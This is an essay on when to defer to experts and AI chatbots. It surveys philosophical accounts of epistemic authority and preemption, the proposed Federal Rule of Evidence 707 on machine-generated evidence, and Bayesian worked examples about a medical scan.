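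Lederman and Mahowald examine the library comparison in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They call the view that language models transmit content, as photocopiers and printing presses do, but create none "bibliotechnism". One objection is that models write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald answer that these could get their meaning from the human text on which the model depends. Bibliotechnism has more difficulty with a model that uses a new name to refer to a new thing, because no earlier human use of the name could have fixed what it refers to. On some philosophical accounts, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. On those accounts, a model's use of new names in this way is some evidence that it has beliefs and intentions.

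Tom's question doesn't raise this problem, since people gave "pseudoephedrine" its meaning long before there were chatbots. Bibliotechnism may therefore be right about what the words in the answer he got mean. But Tom wants to know whether the answer is true, which he can't learn from a theory of meaning.

In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Ori Freiman proposes a new category, "technology-based beliefs", for what users acquire from these systems. Freiman's reason is that instruments don't normally converse, and testimony normally comes from people with intentions and responsibilities. The new category describes Tom's position more accurately than the older ones do, but it doesn't by itself settle when such a belief is justified.

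The older categories remain useful because each suggests something for Tom to check. If he thinks of the chatbot as an instrument, he will ask how accurate it is on similar questions. If he thinks of it as a speaker, he should ask who is responsible for its mistakes and what they stand to gain. If he thinks of it as a library, he should look for the original text. On the evidential view, all these checks help him estimate how much more likely the chatbot is to advise against the drug if the drug is risky for him than if it is safe. If the chatbot advised against every drug, its advice would give him no evidence about the risk of this one, whichever category the chatbot belonged to.

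### Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority

A chatbot with a good enough record could be much better placed than Tom to answer questions about medicines. Philosophers disagree about whether this would make it an epistemic authority for him, partly because they wrote their definitions with people in mind. Goldman, for example, defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs than most people. If a diagnostic program has no beliefs, it can't meet this definition, however accurate its diagnoses are.

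Rico Hauswald, in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), thinks AI systems can still be authorities. He argues that the usual picture, in which an authority has beliefs and intentionally passes them on to laypeople through testimony, is too closely modelled on human beings. There is a good case for his position, because Tom wants the right answer from an authority. If he is much more likely to get it by following the system than his own judgement, the system's answer should have special weight for him, whether or not the system believes it. Benjamin Lange also accepts that some AI systems are authorities, and asks whether their verdicts should replace a user's own reasons.

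Ferrario, Facchini and Termine take the opposite side in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise by a person's intellectual abilities and character. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems do not have, and intellectual abilities that the systems do not show, so high predictive accuracy is not enough to make a system an expert. But they think a person who successfully makes an AI system part of her own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. In their view, questions about trust in AI and about any duty to rely on it should be about the hybrid.

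This works well for a cardiologist who reads tracings with a program she knows thoroughly. Tom, alone with his chatbot, can't supply the understanding it lacks, so together they would presumably not form an expert. Yet if the chatbot's answers to questions like his were as accurate as the cardiologist's, it would be strange for him to give them much less weight just because neither he nor the chatbot understood them.

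Some critics of medical AI argue that because doctors look for causes, whereas AI systems find statistical patterns, the systems should remain tools under the authority of medical practice. This objection concerns understanding, but it also bears on reliability. Suppose a program predicts heart failure partly from the type of scanner, because one hospital uses its portable scanner only for the sickest patients. The program will do well there and badly in a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone. The objection has less force against Tom's chatbot, which gave him a causal explanation, although that explanation may have played no part in producing the answer.

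Other critics object that language models are insincere, or at least incapable of sincerity. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines* makes this complaint in its title. *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for whether it is true. A system built to produce plausible text fits this description even when the text is true.

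A chatbot that was never wrong about medicines might still have no beliefs, understand nothing and be incapable of sincerity. Tom would be foolish to take the decongestant for any of those reasons. They might be reasons not to admire or blame the chatbot, but they would not make its answer less likely to be true, so they should not affect his beliefs.

Real chatbots make mistakes, so the objections matter indirectly for them. Understanding helps a doctor notice that a patient is unusual, and concern for the truth leads her to admit when she doesn't know. If a chatbot has neither, Tom needs to know whether anything else, such as thorough testing, protects him from the mistakes that understanding and concern for the truth would have prevented.

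### Machine evidence in American courts

American judges have faced a practical version of this dispute. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's opinion will help the judge or jury, is based on enough facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule doesn't clearly cover an AI system's conclusion if no expert presents it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the rules.

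The law also can't easily treat such a result as ordinary testimony. The hearsay rule generally stops parties from using an out-of-court statement to prove what it asserts, so that the other side can cross-examine the speaker. Furman's report notes that the rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The 2025 draft, which appears in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness but that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court would have to find that this evidence met the same four requirements as an expert's opinion. The draft exempted "the output of basic scientific instruments". As an example of what the rule would cover, UIC Law Library describes a malpractice case in which an AI system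 analyses the plaintiff's symptoms and concludes that the doctor missed a diagnosis.

The version released for public comment in August 2025 differed slightly. Under its main sentence, a court "may admit the evidence only if it satisfies" the requirements (National Law Review, *Ai Forensic Tools*, 2026). The exemption now referred to "simple" instruments, and the law firm Proskauer gives thermometers and scales as examples.

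The draft thus put a thermometer and a diagnostic system in different classes. Commenters widely considered the exemption vague and unnecessary, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, feared that "machine-generated" would cover location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. The law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. One objection in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) was that the rule made readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit machines. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the draft, thought existing rules were enough. Others worried that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts they would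 need.

On May 7, 2026, after two hearings and more than 70 written comments, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It drafted a new version for further study. The new version drops the exemption for instruments and covers only "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It also does not cover facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

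Under the new version, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, courts should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the evidence should usually fail, though an expert could overcome this by explaining the training and presenting good validation studies.

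If Tom wanted to use his chatbot's answer in court as an expert opinion, its fluent explanation would not be enough. He would need evidence that the system answers questions like his accurately. This requirement is close to the evidential view. But the note also says that even when a system meets this requirement, jurors may find it harder to see weaknesses in its output than in the opinion of a human expert, whom they can watch a lawyer cross-examine. The note therefore suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

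Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, also declined to act on the rule in June and sent it back for more work. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The drafting committee heard from outside experts in Boston on October 15, 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) describes panelists struggling to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", and reports no decision on Rule 707. The committee also discussed deepfakes, which raise the different question of whether a recording is what the party offering it claims it is. The committee appeared split on whether to act on deepfakes, perhaps because only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had reported a deepfake challenge.

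By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, partly because they could not agree on how to define AI, according to *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026). In the meantime, National Law Review notes, a party can usually get an AI-generated damages estimate admitted by showing that it is relevant and authentic, without a hearing on whether the system is reliable.

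## Knowing more and reasoning better as grounds for deference

A low error rate shows that a source is usually right, but not why. The source may have more evidence than you, or it may be better at working out what the evidence supports. The difference matters once you know something the source doesn't.

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, distinguishes two kinds of expert. A database expert deserves deference because she has more evidence, and an analyst expert because she is better at judging what a body of evidence supports. Two people can be experts for each other in these different ways. A nurse who has watched a patient all night is a database expert for the consultant who arrives in the morning, so he should take her word for what happened overnight. He is an analyst expert for her, so she should usually accept his judgment about what it means.

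Many experts both know more than we do and reason better. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of his local weather forecaster, who has all the information about the weather that he has and more, and whose way of forming opinions he accepts. He describes two situations in which he shouldn't simply adopt her forecast. In one, she has plenty of data but is very drunk. In the other, she is sober and competent but doesn't know that he has been seeding the clouds to make it rain. If she then puts the chance of rain at 5%, he shouldn't adopt that figure, but he shouldn't ignore it either, since she still knows far more about the weather than he does. Roughly, he should believe what she would believe if she learned about the seeding.

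### Experts and gurus

Elga states the two kinds of deference as formulas. P stands for your probabilities, P′ for the advisor's, and H for the claim in question. You treat the advisor as an "expert" if

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H)

This means that on learning her probability for H, you adopt it. You treat her as a "guru" if

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where X is whatever relevant information you have and she lacks. Here you adopt the probability she would give H if she also knew X. If you know nothing that she doesn't, the two formulas give the same result.

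The guru formula suits Hall's analyst expert because it separates her judgment from her information. The expert formula suits a database expert only if she also handles her evidence well. For example, a clerk who holds a patient's whole file but can't interpret it has more evidence than the doctor, but the doctor should ask for the file rather than adopt the clerk's opinion about the diagnosis.

Elga also applies the formulas to a person's own future opinions. Under the Reflection Principle, you should treat your future self as an expert. But Joe, who had sushi for breakfast, expects to forget it within a year. If he followed the principle, he would have to doubt it now, which would be absurd. He should instead treat his future self as a guru and ask what that self would think if it still had this morning's memories.

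Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because you can't be certain of your own ability to pick good advisors.

### Private evidence in the scan example

In the scan example, half of the patients have the disease, and someone who hears the specialist report the sign should think it 86% likely that the patient is ill. Now suppose the patient mentions a fact that the specialist didn't know, and that this fact is ten times as common among the healthy patients as among the ill ones. Suppose also that it has no connection with the scan beyond this: among ill patients, those with the trait have the same scans as those without it, and likewise among healthy ones. The probability that he is ill is then

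(0.86 × 1) / (0.86 × 1 + 0.14 × 10) ≈ 0.38

The specialist has made no mistake, and her verdict still matters a lot. The patient's fact alone would put the probability at about 9%. Averaging 86% and 9% to get about 48% would also be wrong, because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds.

The specialist can even be perfectly calibrated, meaning that her stated confidence matches how often she is right. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, observes that calibration would justify adopting an expert's number, at least for events that happen repeatedly. But suppose that 86 of every 100 patients to whom she says "86%" are ill, while only 38 of every 100 of those who also have the trait are ill. Her figure is right for the whole group, but a patient who knows he has the trait knows that it is wrong for patients like him. So "preemption", the idea that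 an authority's verdict replaces your own reasons, is hardest to accept when the authority never had those reasons.

This patient could correct the figure himself because he knew how strong his evidence was and that it was independent of the scan. Patients seldom know either of these things. Suppose he once had an operation that leaves scars resembling the sign. He may reasonably think the operation irrelevant, because it is equally common among the ill and the healthy. But among patients who have had it, 80% of the healthy show the sign, instead of the usual 10%, while the figure for the ill stays at 90%. The specialist would then report the sign in 86% of ill patients who have had the operation and in 77% of healthy ones. Given her report, he is only 53% likely to be ill.

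The patient knows about the operation and the specialist knows how operations affect scans, so neither can reach 53% alone. In Elga's terms, the patient has the information X, but only the specialist can work out P′(H | X). Deferring to a better reasoner therefore requires telling her what you know, including things that seem unimportant.

Alternatively, the specialist could give the patient several answers, such as "86%, but 53% if you've had this operation." The patient can then pick the one that applies to him without revealing his history. Roussos objects that the standard model of deference covers only reports of a plain probability, although experts also report conditional probabilities, comparisons and expected values. He proposes that hearers treat any such report as a constraint their new credences must satisfy, and otherwise change their credences as little as possible.

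He also has to know what the specialist has already taken into account. If she says "38%" after reading about the trait in his file, and he corrects for the trait again, he will end up at about 6%.

Another difficulty, which Roussos raises, is that nobody can adopt both probabilities when two experts disagree. Someone who adopts 86% from one specialist and then 53% from another ends up at 53%, but would have ended up at 86% if he had seen them in the opposite order. It helps to find out whether the specialists disagree because of their evidence or their judgment. If only one of them knew about the operation, telling the other may end the disagreement. If both knew, he has to decide whose judgment is better or find some way to combine their opinions.

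### Experts who doubt themselves

So far the specialist has had no doubt that she is the right person to ask. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert "modest" if she is not certain that her opinions are the ones to defer to. Many good experts are modest, and the usual formulas for deference don't work for them.

Suppose an infection is either bacterial or viral, and you think the two are equally likely. Dr Adams is the right expert if it is bacterial, and Dr Brown if it is viral. Adams is 90% confident that it is bacterial, and Brown is 80% confident that it is viral, so neither is sure that she is the right expert.

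Dorst and colleagues use "Reflection" for the rule that you should adopt the expert's probabilities, given what they are. Suppose the right expert turns out to be Adams. Under Reflection, you should be 90% confident that the infection is bacterial. But Adams is the right expert only if the infection is bacterial, so you should be certain that it is, and so no consistent set of probabilities satisfies Reflection in this case.

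One repair, "New Reflection", is to adopt the opinion the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. This resembles treating her as a guru, where the extra information is that she is the expert. Adams would then become certain that the infection is bacterial, just as you are. Dorst and colleagues accept this rule but show that it is too weak. Change the example so that Adams gives "bacterial" only 20% and Brown gives "viral" only 20%. Each would still learn the cause if she learned that she was the right expert, so you still satisfy New Reflection. Yet the right expert, whichever she is, gives the true cause only 20%. If you let her place an even bet for you on the cause of the infection, you would be certain to lose.

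Their solution defines deference in terms of decisions. You defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you expect to do at least as well by using her probabilities as by using your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. The decision uses her probabilities but still serves your aims. In the original example, you would let the right expert bet for you, since both doctors favour the truth in the cases where they are the right expert, but in the changed example you would refuse. The definition therefore allows for modest experts without requiring deference to someone who is reliably wrong.

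Dorst and colleagues prove that this preference is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E is your own estimate, or expected value. If you learn that the expert expects at least two inches of rain, you should expect at least two inches as well. The same holds in the other direction, so that if she expects at most two inches, you should too. For a claim that is simply true or false, the estimate is its probability.

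The principle has to cover quantities because agreement about single claims isn't enough. In one example, you give three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A bet pays 29 in the first but loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. For any claim and any threshold, if you learn that the expert's credence is at least that high, yours will be too, and the same holds for claims conditional on other claims. But the expert would take the bet whatever her probabilities turned out to be, and by your probabilities it loses 0.26 on average.

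Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A reasonable measure is, roughly, one on which people expect to score best by giving their honest estimate. If you expect the expert to do better only on one popular measure, the squared error of her probabilities, you may still have good reason not to let her decide for you.

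### When 75% should move you to 70%

People normally defer to an expert only on some questions. *Local Trust*, an essay based on this work, gives the example of the US National Weather Service, whose forecasts you should probably use when deciding whether to take an umbrella. If it began to forecast what Nvidia shares will be worth in ten years, you should probably ignore those forecasts.

The essay then describes a forecaster, Alice, who gives only four forecasts for rain. Over 30 typical days, you expect her record to look like this:

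| Alice's forecast | Days | Days on which it rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 10 | 7 |
| 25% | 12 | 3 |
| 0% | 6 | 0 |

It rains on 12 of the 30 days, so you are 40% confident of rain before hearing her forecast. If you learn that she is *at least* 75% confident, you should become 75% confident, as Total Trust requires, because it rains on 9 of the 12 days when she is that confident. But even though you totally trust her about rain, you should be only 70% confident if you learn that she is *exactly* 75% confident, because it rains on 7 of the 10 days when she gives that forecast.

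A bet shows why both attitudes make sense. Each day you can pay $72 for a ticket that is worth $100 if it rains. Without Alice, you would never buy one, so you would break even. If you let Alice decide, she buys a ticket on the 12 days when she is at least 75% confident. She spends $864 and collects $900, so you gain $36. If you hear her forecast and then decide for yourself, you buy only on the 2 days when she is certain, and you gain $56.

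So Alice's probabilities are better than your initial ones, and the ones you have after hearing hers are better still. Alice knows more than you about the weather, but you know something about her forecasts that she has not allowed for. Roussos defends adopting imperfect experts' probabilities partly because we usually don't know in which direction they are off, but you do know this about Alice's.

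None of this requires Alice to be modest. If you deferred to a self-assured expert on every question, Total Trust would again require you to copy her exactly, because you would also defer to her about how often it rains when she says 75%. But you trust Alice only about rain, so you can keep your own view of that frequency.

### What to tell an AI system

An AI system trained on far more medical text than any doctor could read is like a database expert on medicine. A system that combines several findings more accurately than a doctor can is like an analyst expert. One system may be both, but the user is still the database expert on matters such as what operation he had, which medicines are in his cupboard and how he felt this morning, because he has evidence about them that the system's training and skill don't supply.

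Suppose the patient gives a chatbot all the figures for the scan, adds that the specialist has reported the sign, and asks how likely he is to be ill. The chatbot answers 86% and shows its calculation. That is the right answer for a patient about whom nothing else is known, but he didn't mention that he has the trait that is ten times as common among the healthy, which lowers his probability of illness to 38%. He can't discover the problem by checking the calculation, because every step is correct. A more capable system couldn't get 38% from the same prompt either, though it might ask whether there was anything else to consider.

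The same thing can happen without any numbers. A landlord asks whether he may evict a tenant who has missed two months' rent, and doesn't mention a letter in which he agreed to accept late payment. The system may state the law on missed rent correctly, but its answer doesn't fit his tenancy because it doesn't know about the letter.

A user who thinks his operation is irrelevant won't put that missing fact in the prompt, but he can ask which further facts would change the answer, and by how much. He can then use the system's wider information to learn which of his own facts matter, and get the kind of conditional answer the specialist could have given. If the system has access to his records, he should ask which of them it used, so that he doesn't count the same fact twice.

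Once he has supplied the fact, he depends on the system to weigh it properly. He can ask the question with and without the fact to see whether it changes the answer. If the chatbot still gives 86% after he mentions the trait, it may have all the statistics he needs, but he shouldn't treat it as a guru. If the figure drops, he knows that the fact affected the answer, but not whether the system weighed it properly.

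Some private evidence is hard to put into a prompt. A nurse may see that a patient looks worse than yesterday but be unable to say what has changed. A system that receives only his temperature and blood pressure can't take her impression into account, so she has a reason to depart from its estimate. How far she should depart depends on how often such impressions are right. People who override a good predictor don't always improve on it.

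## Should an authority's verdict replace your own reasons?

A nurse who thinks a patient looks worse has evidence that the system lacks. A layperson often has only his own opinion about evidence the expert has already examined. For example, a patient may think he sees the sign of a disease on his scan, and then hear from the specialist that it isn't there. On the total evidence view, her verdict is one reason, perhaps a very strong one, which he should weigh together with his own. On the preemption view, her verdict replaces his own reasons, and he should stop using them to decide whether he is ill.

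### From commands to beliefs

The idea of preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was mainly interested in the authority to tell people what to do. Suppose two business partners take a dispute to an arbitrator. She should decide it by the reasons that already apply to them, such as the terms of their contract. Once she has decided, neither partner can refuse to comply by pointing to the contract again, because they went to her to settle what it required. Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* has three parts:

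1. An authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
2. The normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would comply better with the reasons that apply to you by following her directives than by trying to follow those reasons yourself.
3. Her directive gives you a reason to act, and you should let it replace some of your other reasons, not add it to them.

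An authority's verdict replaces only your reasons against doing what she directs. You may still refrain from killing both because killing is wrong and because the law forbids it.

Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). As Jäger explains, she thinks you should treat someone as an authority when you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by trying to work it out yourself. According to her preemption thesis, the authority's belief then provides a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p and is not simply added to ...".

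According to the thesis, you should adopt the authority's belief, or her credence if she has one, and hold it only because she does. Zagzebski lets you remember your own reasons but not use them. Her thesis goes further than Raz's because it also covers your reasons for agreeing with the authority.

### The track-record argument

Zagzebski's main argument, which she takes from Raz, appeals to the authority's record:

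1. On questions of this kind, the authority is right more often than you are.
2. If you always adopt her verdict, you will be right as often as she is.
3. If you weigh her verdict against your own reasons, you will sometimes reach a different verdict.
4. When your verdict differs from hers, hers is more likely to be right.
5. So you will be right more often if you always adopt her verdict than if you weigh it against your own reasons.
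6. So you should let her verdict replace your reasons.

The argument is persuasive when applied to people who simply trust their own judgment. Suppose the patient recognises the sign correctly 70% of the time, whether it is there or not. If he relies on his own reading, he will be right about whether he is ill 66% of the time. The specialist's reports are right 86% of the time, so his accuracy is 20 percentage points lower if he goes by his own reading whenever he and the specialist disagree.

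But premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 1. The authority may be right more often overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where a careful layperson departs from her verdict, because he departs only when he knows something important that she doesn't. The patient whose trait is ten times as common among healthy people was in this position. Jäger gives an example from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation he chose an altitude of 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. That was probably sensible, but Bocheński couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons for his original plan.

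### The verdict as an undercutting defeater

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a more limited kind of preemption based on defeaters, which are pieces of information that remove support for a belief. A defeater can rebut a belief by counting against the belief itself, or undercut it by discrediting its basis. In *Preemptive Authority* (2021), Grundmann illustrates undercutting with the example of Fred, who sees some widgets that look red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red, however vividly, is no longer a reason to think so.

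Grundmann thinks that an expert's verdict does the same to a layperson's own assessment of the evidence. His argument is roughly this:

1. If a layperson adds his own assessment of the evidence to the expert's verdict, his credence will differ at least slightly from hers.
2. The expert has very probably considered the same evidence and is better at judging it, so a credence that differs from hers is probably not the rational response to it.
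3. So a layperson who also uses his own assessment will probably end up with an irrational credence.

The argument works only if the layperson has no reason to think that he has relevant evidence the expert hasn't considered, that the expert relied on considerations from outside her field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Grundmann also defines a field by its methods, not its objects. An astronomer can predict a comet's return much better than a layperson, but she is no better at seeing whether it is in the sky tonight.

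Jennifer Lackey, one of the main critics of preemption, objects to the first premise. She argues that a layperson could give the expert's verdict so much weight that he always ends up agreeing with her, and still count his own reasons. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, answers that this may work for plain belief but not for credences, since a reason with any weight must change a credence a little. Lackey also suggests that a layperson could adopt all the expert's opinions except where he is sure she is wrong. Hexsel, following Grundmann, replies that laypeople are often sure of things that are false, and that their certainty often comes from knowing too little about the subject.

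Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) gives the most recent version of the view and answers the ten most common challenges to it. Grundmann explains preemption as higher-order defeat, which makes an expert's verdict resemble the drug in Christensen's coffee. The layperson still has his evidence, but he now has reason not to rely on his own judgment of what it supports. Unlike the volunteer who drank the coffee, he also learns what a better judge concluded from the evidence. Grundmann wants his account to let laypeople scrutinise experts, so he claims only that expert testimony *may* make a layperson's own reasoning unusable.

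### What the patient's own reading is worth

The scan example shows how much a layperson's assessment can add. As before, half of the patients are ill, 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy have the sign, and the specialist reads it correctly 95% of the time. Suppose that the patient, with his 70%, makes his mistakes independently of hers. If she reports "absent" and he reads "present", the probability of this combination is

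- for an ill patient: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.06
- for a healthy patient: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.26

He should therefore be 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.26) ≈ 19% confident that he is ill. Her report alone would put him at 14%. Among 1,000 such patients, the four possible combinations look like this:

| Specialist | Patient | Patients | Ill | Probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
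| present | present | 340 | 300 | 88% |
| present | absent | 160 | 130 | 81% |
| absent | present | 160 | 30 | 19% |
| absent | absent | 340 | 40 | 12% |

The total evidence view is right about the credences. Given everything the patient knows, the correct figure is 19%, not 14%, so a credence that differs from the expert's can be rational. The difference can also matter in practice. If a follow-up test is worth having whenever the probability of illness is above 15%, he should have it at 19% but not at 14%.

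A preemptionist can answer that the patient does have new evidence here. The specialist considered the scan, but not the fact that a second reader, who is right 70% of the time, saw the sign. Grundmann's first condition then allows the patient to use this evidence. This answer is consistent, but it concedes a lot, because any layperson who does better than guessing has such evidence.

Grundmann himself accepts that if 1,000 laypeople, each right slightly more than half the time, independently agree on a calculation, they can outweigh an expert who is right 90% of the time. In the scan example, it takes only four people to outweigh the specialist. If all four read scans as well as the patient, make their mistakes independently and see the sign, the probability of illness is about 59% even though the specialist reported "absent". Each of their readings must therefore have some weight.

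The preemption view is right about the verdicts. However the patient reads the scan, his final probability is on the same side of 50% as the specialist's, so he will be right 86% of the time whether he uses his own reading or ignores it. His reading could change the verdict only if he read scans better than she does.

How much he gains in accuracy is a separate question. The philosopher Sofia Bokros bases her account of authority on accuracy. By her definition, which Jäger quotes, someone is an authority for you on a claim if you judge her expected accuracy about it to be higher than your own would be without following her. One way to measure this is by squared error. If the patient's credence is 0.19 and he turns out to be healthy, his error is 0.19², and if he turns out to be ill, it is 0.81². On average, he can expect these errors:

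| How the patient forms his credence | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Uses only his own reading | 0.2244 |
| Averages his probability with the specialist's | 0.1440 |
| Treats the two readings as separate evidence of illness | 0.1213 |
| Adopts the specialist's probability | 0.1204 |
| Combines the readings correctly | 0.1193 |

The specialist plainly meets Bokros's definition of an authority for the patient. He can still do better than copy her, but only by about 1%, and only if he combines their readings without making a mistake. If he averages them, he loses far more than he could have gained. The third row shows a subtler mistake, which is to treat the two readings as separate evidence. The patient and the specialist looked at the same sign, so if it is misleading in his case, it misleads them both. If he forgets this, he arrives at 92% when they agree on "present", and at 24% when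 only he sees the sign. Both figures are too far from hers in the direction of his own reading, and he would have done slightly better to ignore what he saw.

He also needs to know how his mistakes relate to hers. Suppose he makes every mistake she makes, plus others of his own. Then she must be right whenever they disagree, and his "present" should lower his estimate from 14% to 10%. Few patients know even roughly how well they read scans, let alone when they make the same mistakes as a specialist. Someone who doesn't know these things usually does best to adopt her figure, even though the total evidence view is correct about what his evidence supports. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), another of Lackey's papers, similarly concludes that, as a policy, we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with hers.

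### Agreement and unused reasons

Jäger argued in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that preemption looks strangest when the layperson already agrees with the authority. Suppose a patient believes for good reasons that he is ill, and a specialist then confirms it. According to Zagzebski's thesis, he should now believe it only because the specialist does, not for his own reasons. Yet it seems natural for him to conclude that his reasons were good. Jäger adds that good teachers don't want pupils to drop their own reasons, because they want pupils to understand the subject.

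Grundmann replies that even when the layperson and the expert agree, the layperson is safer relying on the expert, because he may have reached the right answer by luck or bad reasoning. This shows that the expert's verdict is a better basis for belief than the layperson's own reasons, but not that it is better than the two together. The scan example suggests that the two together are better, because the patient should be 88% confident when he and the expert both see the sign, and 86% confident when he has only her report.

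Katherine Dormandy makes a more general case for keeping such reasons. As Jäger reports her argument, an authority's word combined with an independent reason for the same claim will often make the claim more probable than the authority's word alone. A second reason also protects you if the first one fails. For example, if a hiker learns that his botanist guide is a fraud, what he read about gentians before the tour still supports his belief that the flowers are gentians. But Dormandy thinks that a layperson's reasons *against* an authority's verdict lose their force once he knows the verdict, because he can assume that the authority considered and rejected them.

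Preemptionists argue that laypeople who add their own reasons to an authority's verdict will count the same reason twice, because the authority has probably already used it. Jäger doubts this. Even if a reason helped convince the authority, that it convinced her is a further fact, and he sees no obstacle to using both the reason and that fact.

Both sides are partly right about the scan. The patient would reach 92% by counting the sign twice, once because he saw it and again because the specialist did, and he isn't entitled to do that. But his reading is still a useful check on hers, so the right figure is 88%. Dormandy's treatment of opposing reasons is harder to reconcile with the example. If the patient reads the sign as present and the specialist doesn't, his reading should raise his estimate from 14% to 19%, a larger change than if he had agreed with her.

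### Outrageous claims and predatory experts

A harder case for preemption is an authority who says something absurd. Lackey asks what a layperson could use to reject the statement if it has replaced all his other reasons. Zagzebski answers that he can stop regarding the speaker as an authority. Grundmann thinks this answer fails, because the layperson would be withdrawing his trust for the same reasons he is no longer allowed to use. Similarly, Fred can't use the widgets' red appearance to conclude that his colleague was wrong about the red light.

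Grundmann's own answer is that a verdict replaces only reasons from the expert's own field. A layperson can still use other kinds of evidence:

- **What other experts think.** If most of them reject the verdict, he may reject it too.
- **Logic.** A biologist's theory can't be true if it contradicts itself.
- **Other subjects.** Anyone who knows a little physics can dismiss a forecast that it will rain potatoes.

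Grundmann considers eight absurd statements, including a calculator's display of "2+2=5", and finds grounds of this sort for rejecting six of them. In the other two, the community is cut off from other experts. If a doctor in such a community tells her patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life, Grundmann accepts that the patient may be rational to believe her.

He adds that many true expert claims also strike laypeople as absurd. If you added 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, it could hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, but most people expect it to stay almost on the ground. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host then opens another that has no prize behind it. Switching to the remaining door doubles her chance of winning, but about 85% of people in experiments stay with their first choice.

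These examples show that a feeling of absurdity isn't enough to reject a claim, but they don't make the prescription any easier to accept. The isolated patient should also consider what it suggests about the doctor. Suppose that one apparent doctor in 1,000 is an impostor, and that an impostor is 10,000 times as likely as a real doctor to prescribe 4,000 pills an hour. After hearing the prescription, he should think she is about ten times as likely to be an impostor as a real doctor. Grundmann can't allow this calculation, because the patient's only ground for the figure of 10,000 is his own opinion of what so many pills would do to him. But his reasons for thinking that she is a competent doctor are fallible too, and it is hard to see why they should always take precedence over that opinion. Grundmann concedes in a footnote that if you have only weak evidence of a person's expertise, her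 verdict only partly defeats your own reasons, which leads back towards weighing her verdict against them.

Lackey's second case concerns experts who abuse their position. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), she presents it as a new problem for every version of preemption. One of her examples, as Hexsel describes it, is an American gynaecologist who used his standing to assault thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor tells an alarmed patient that what he is doing is standard practice, he is making a medical claim, so preemption seems to require her to believe him and disregard her own reasons for thinking otherwise.

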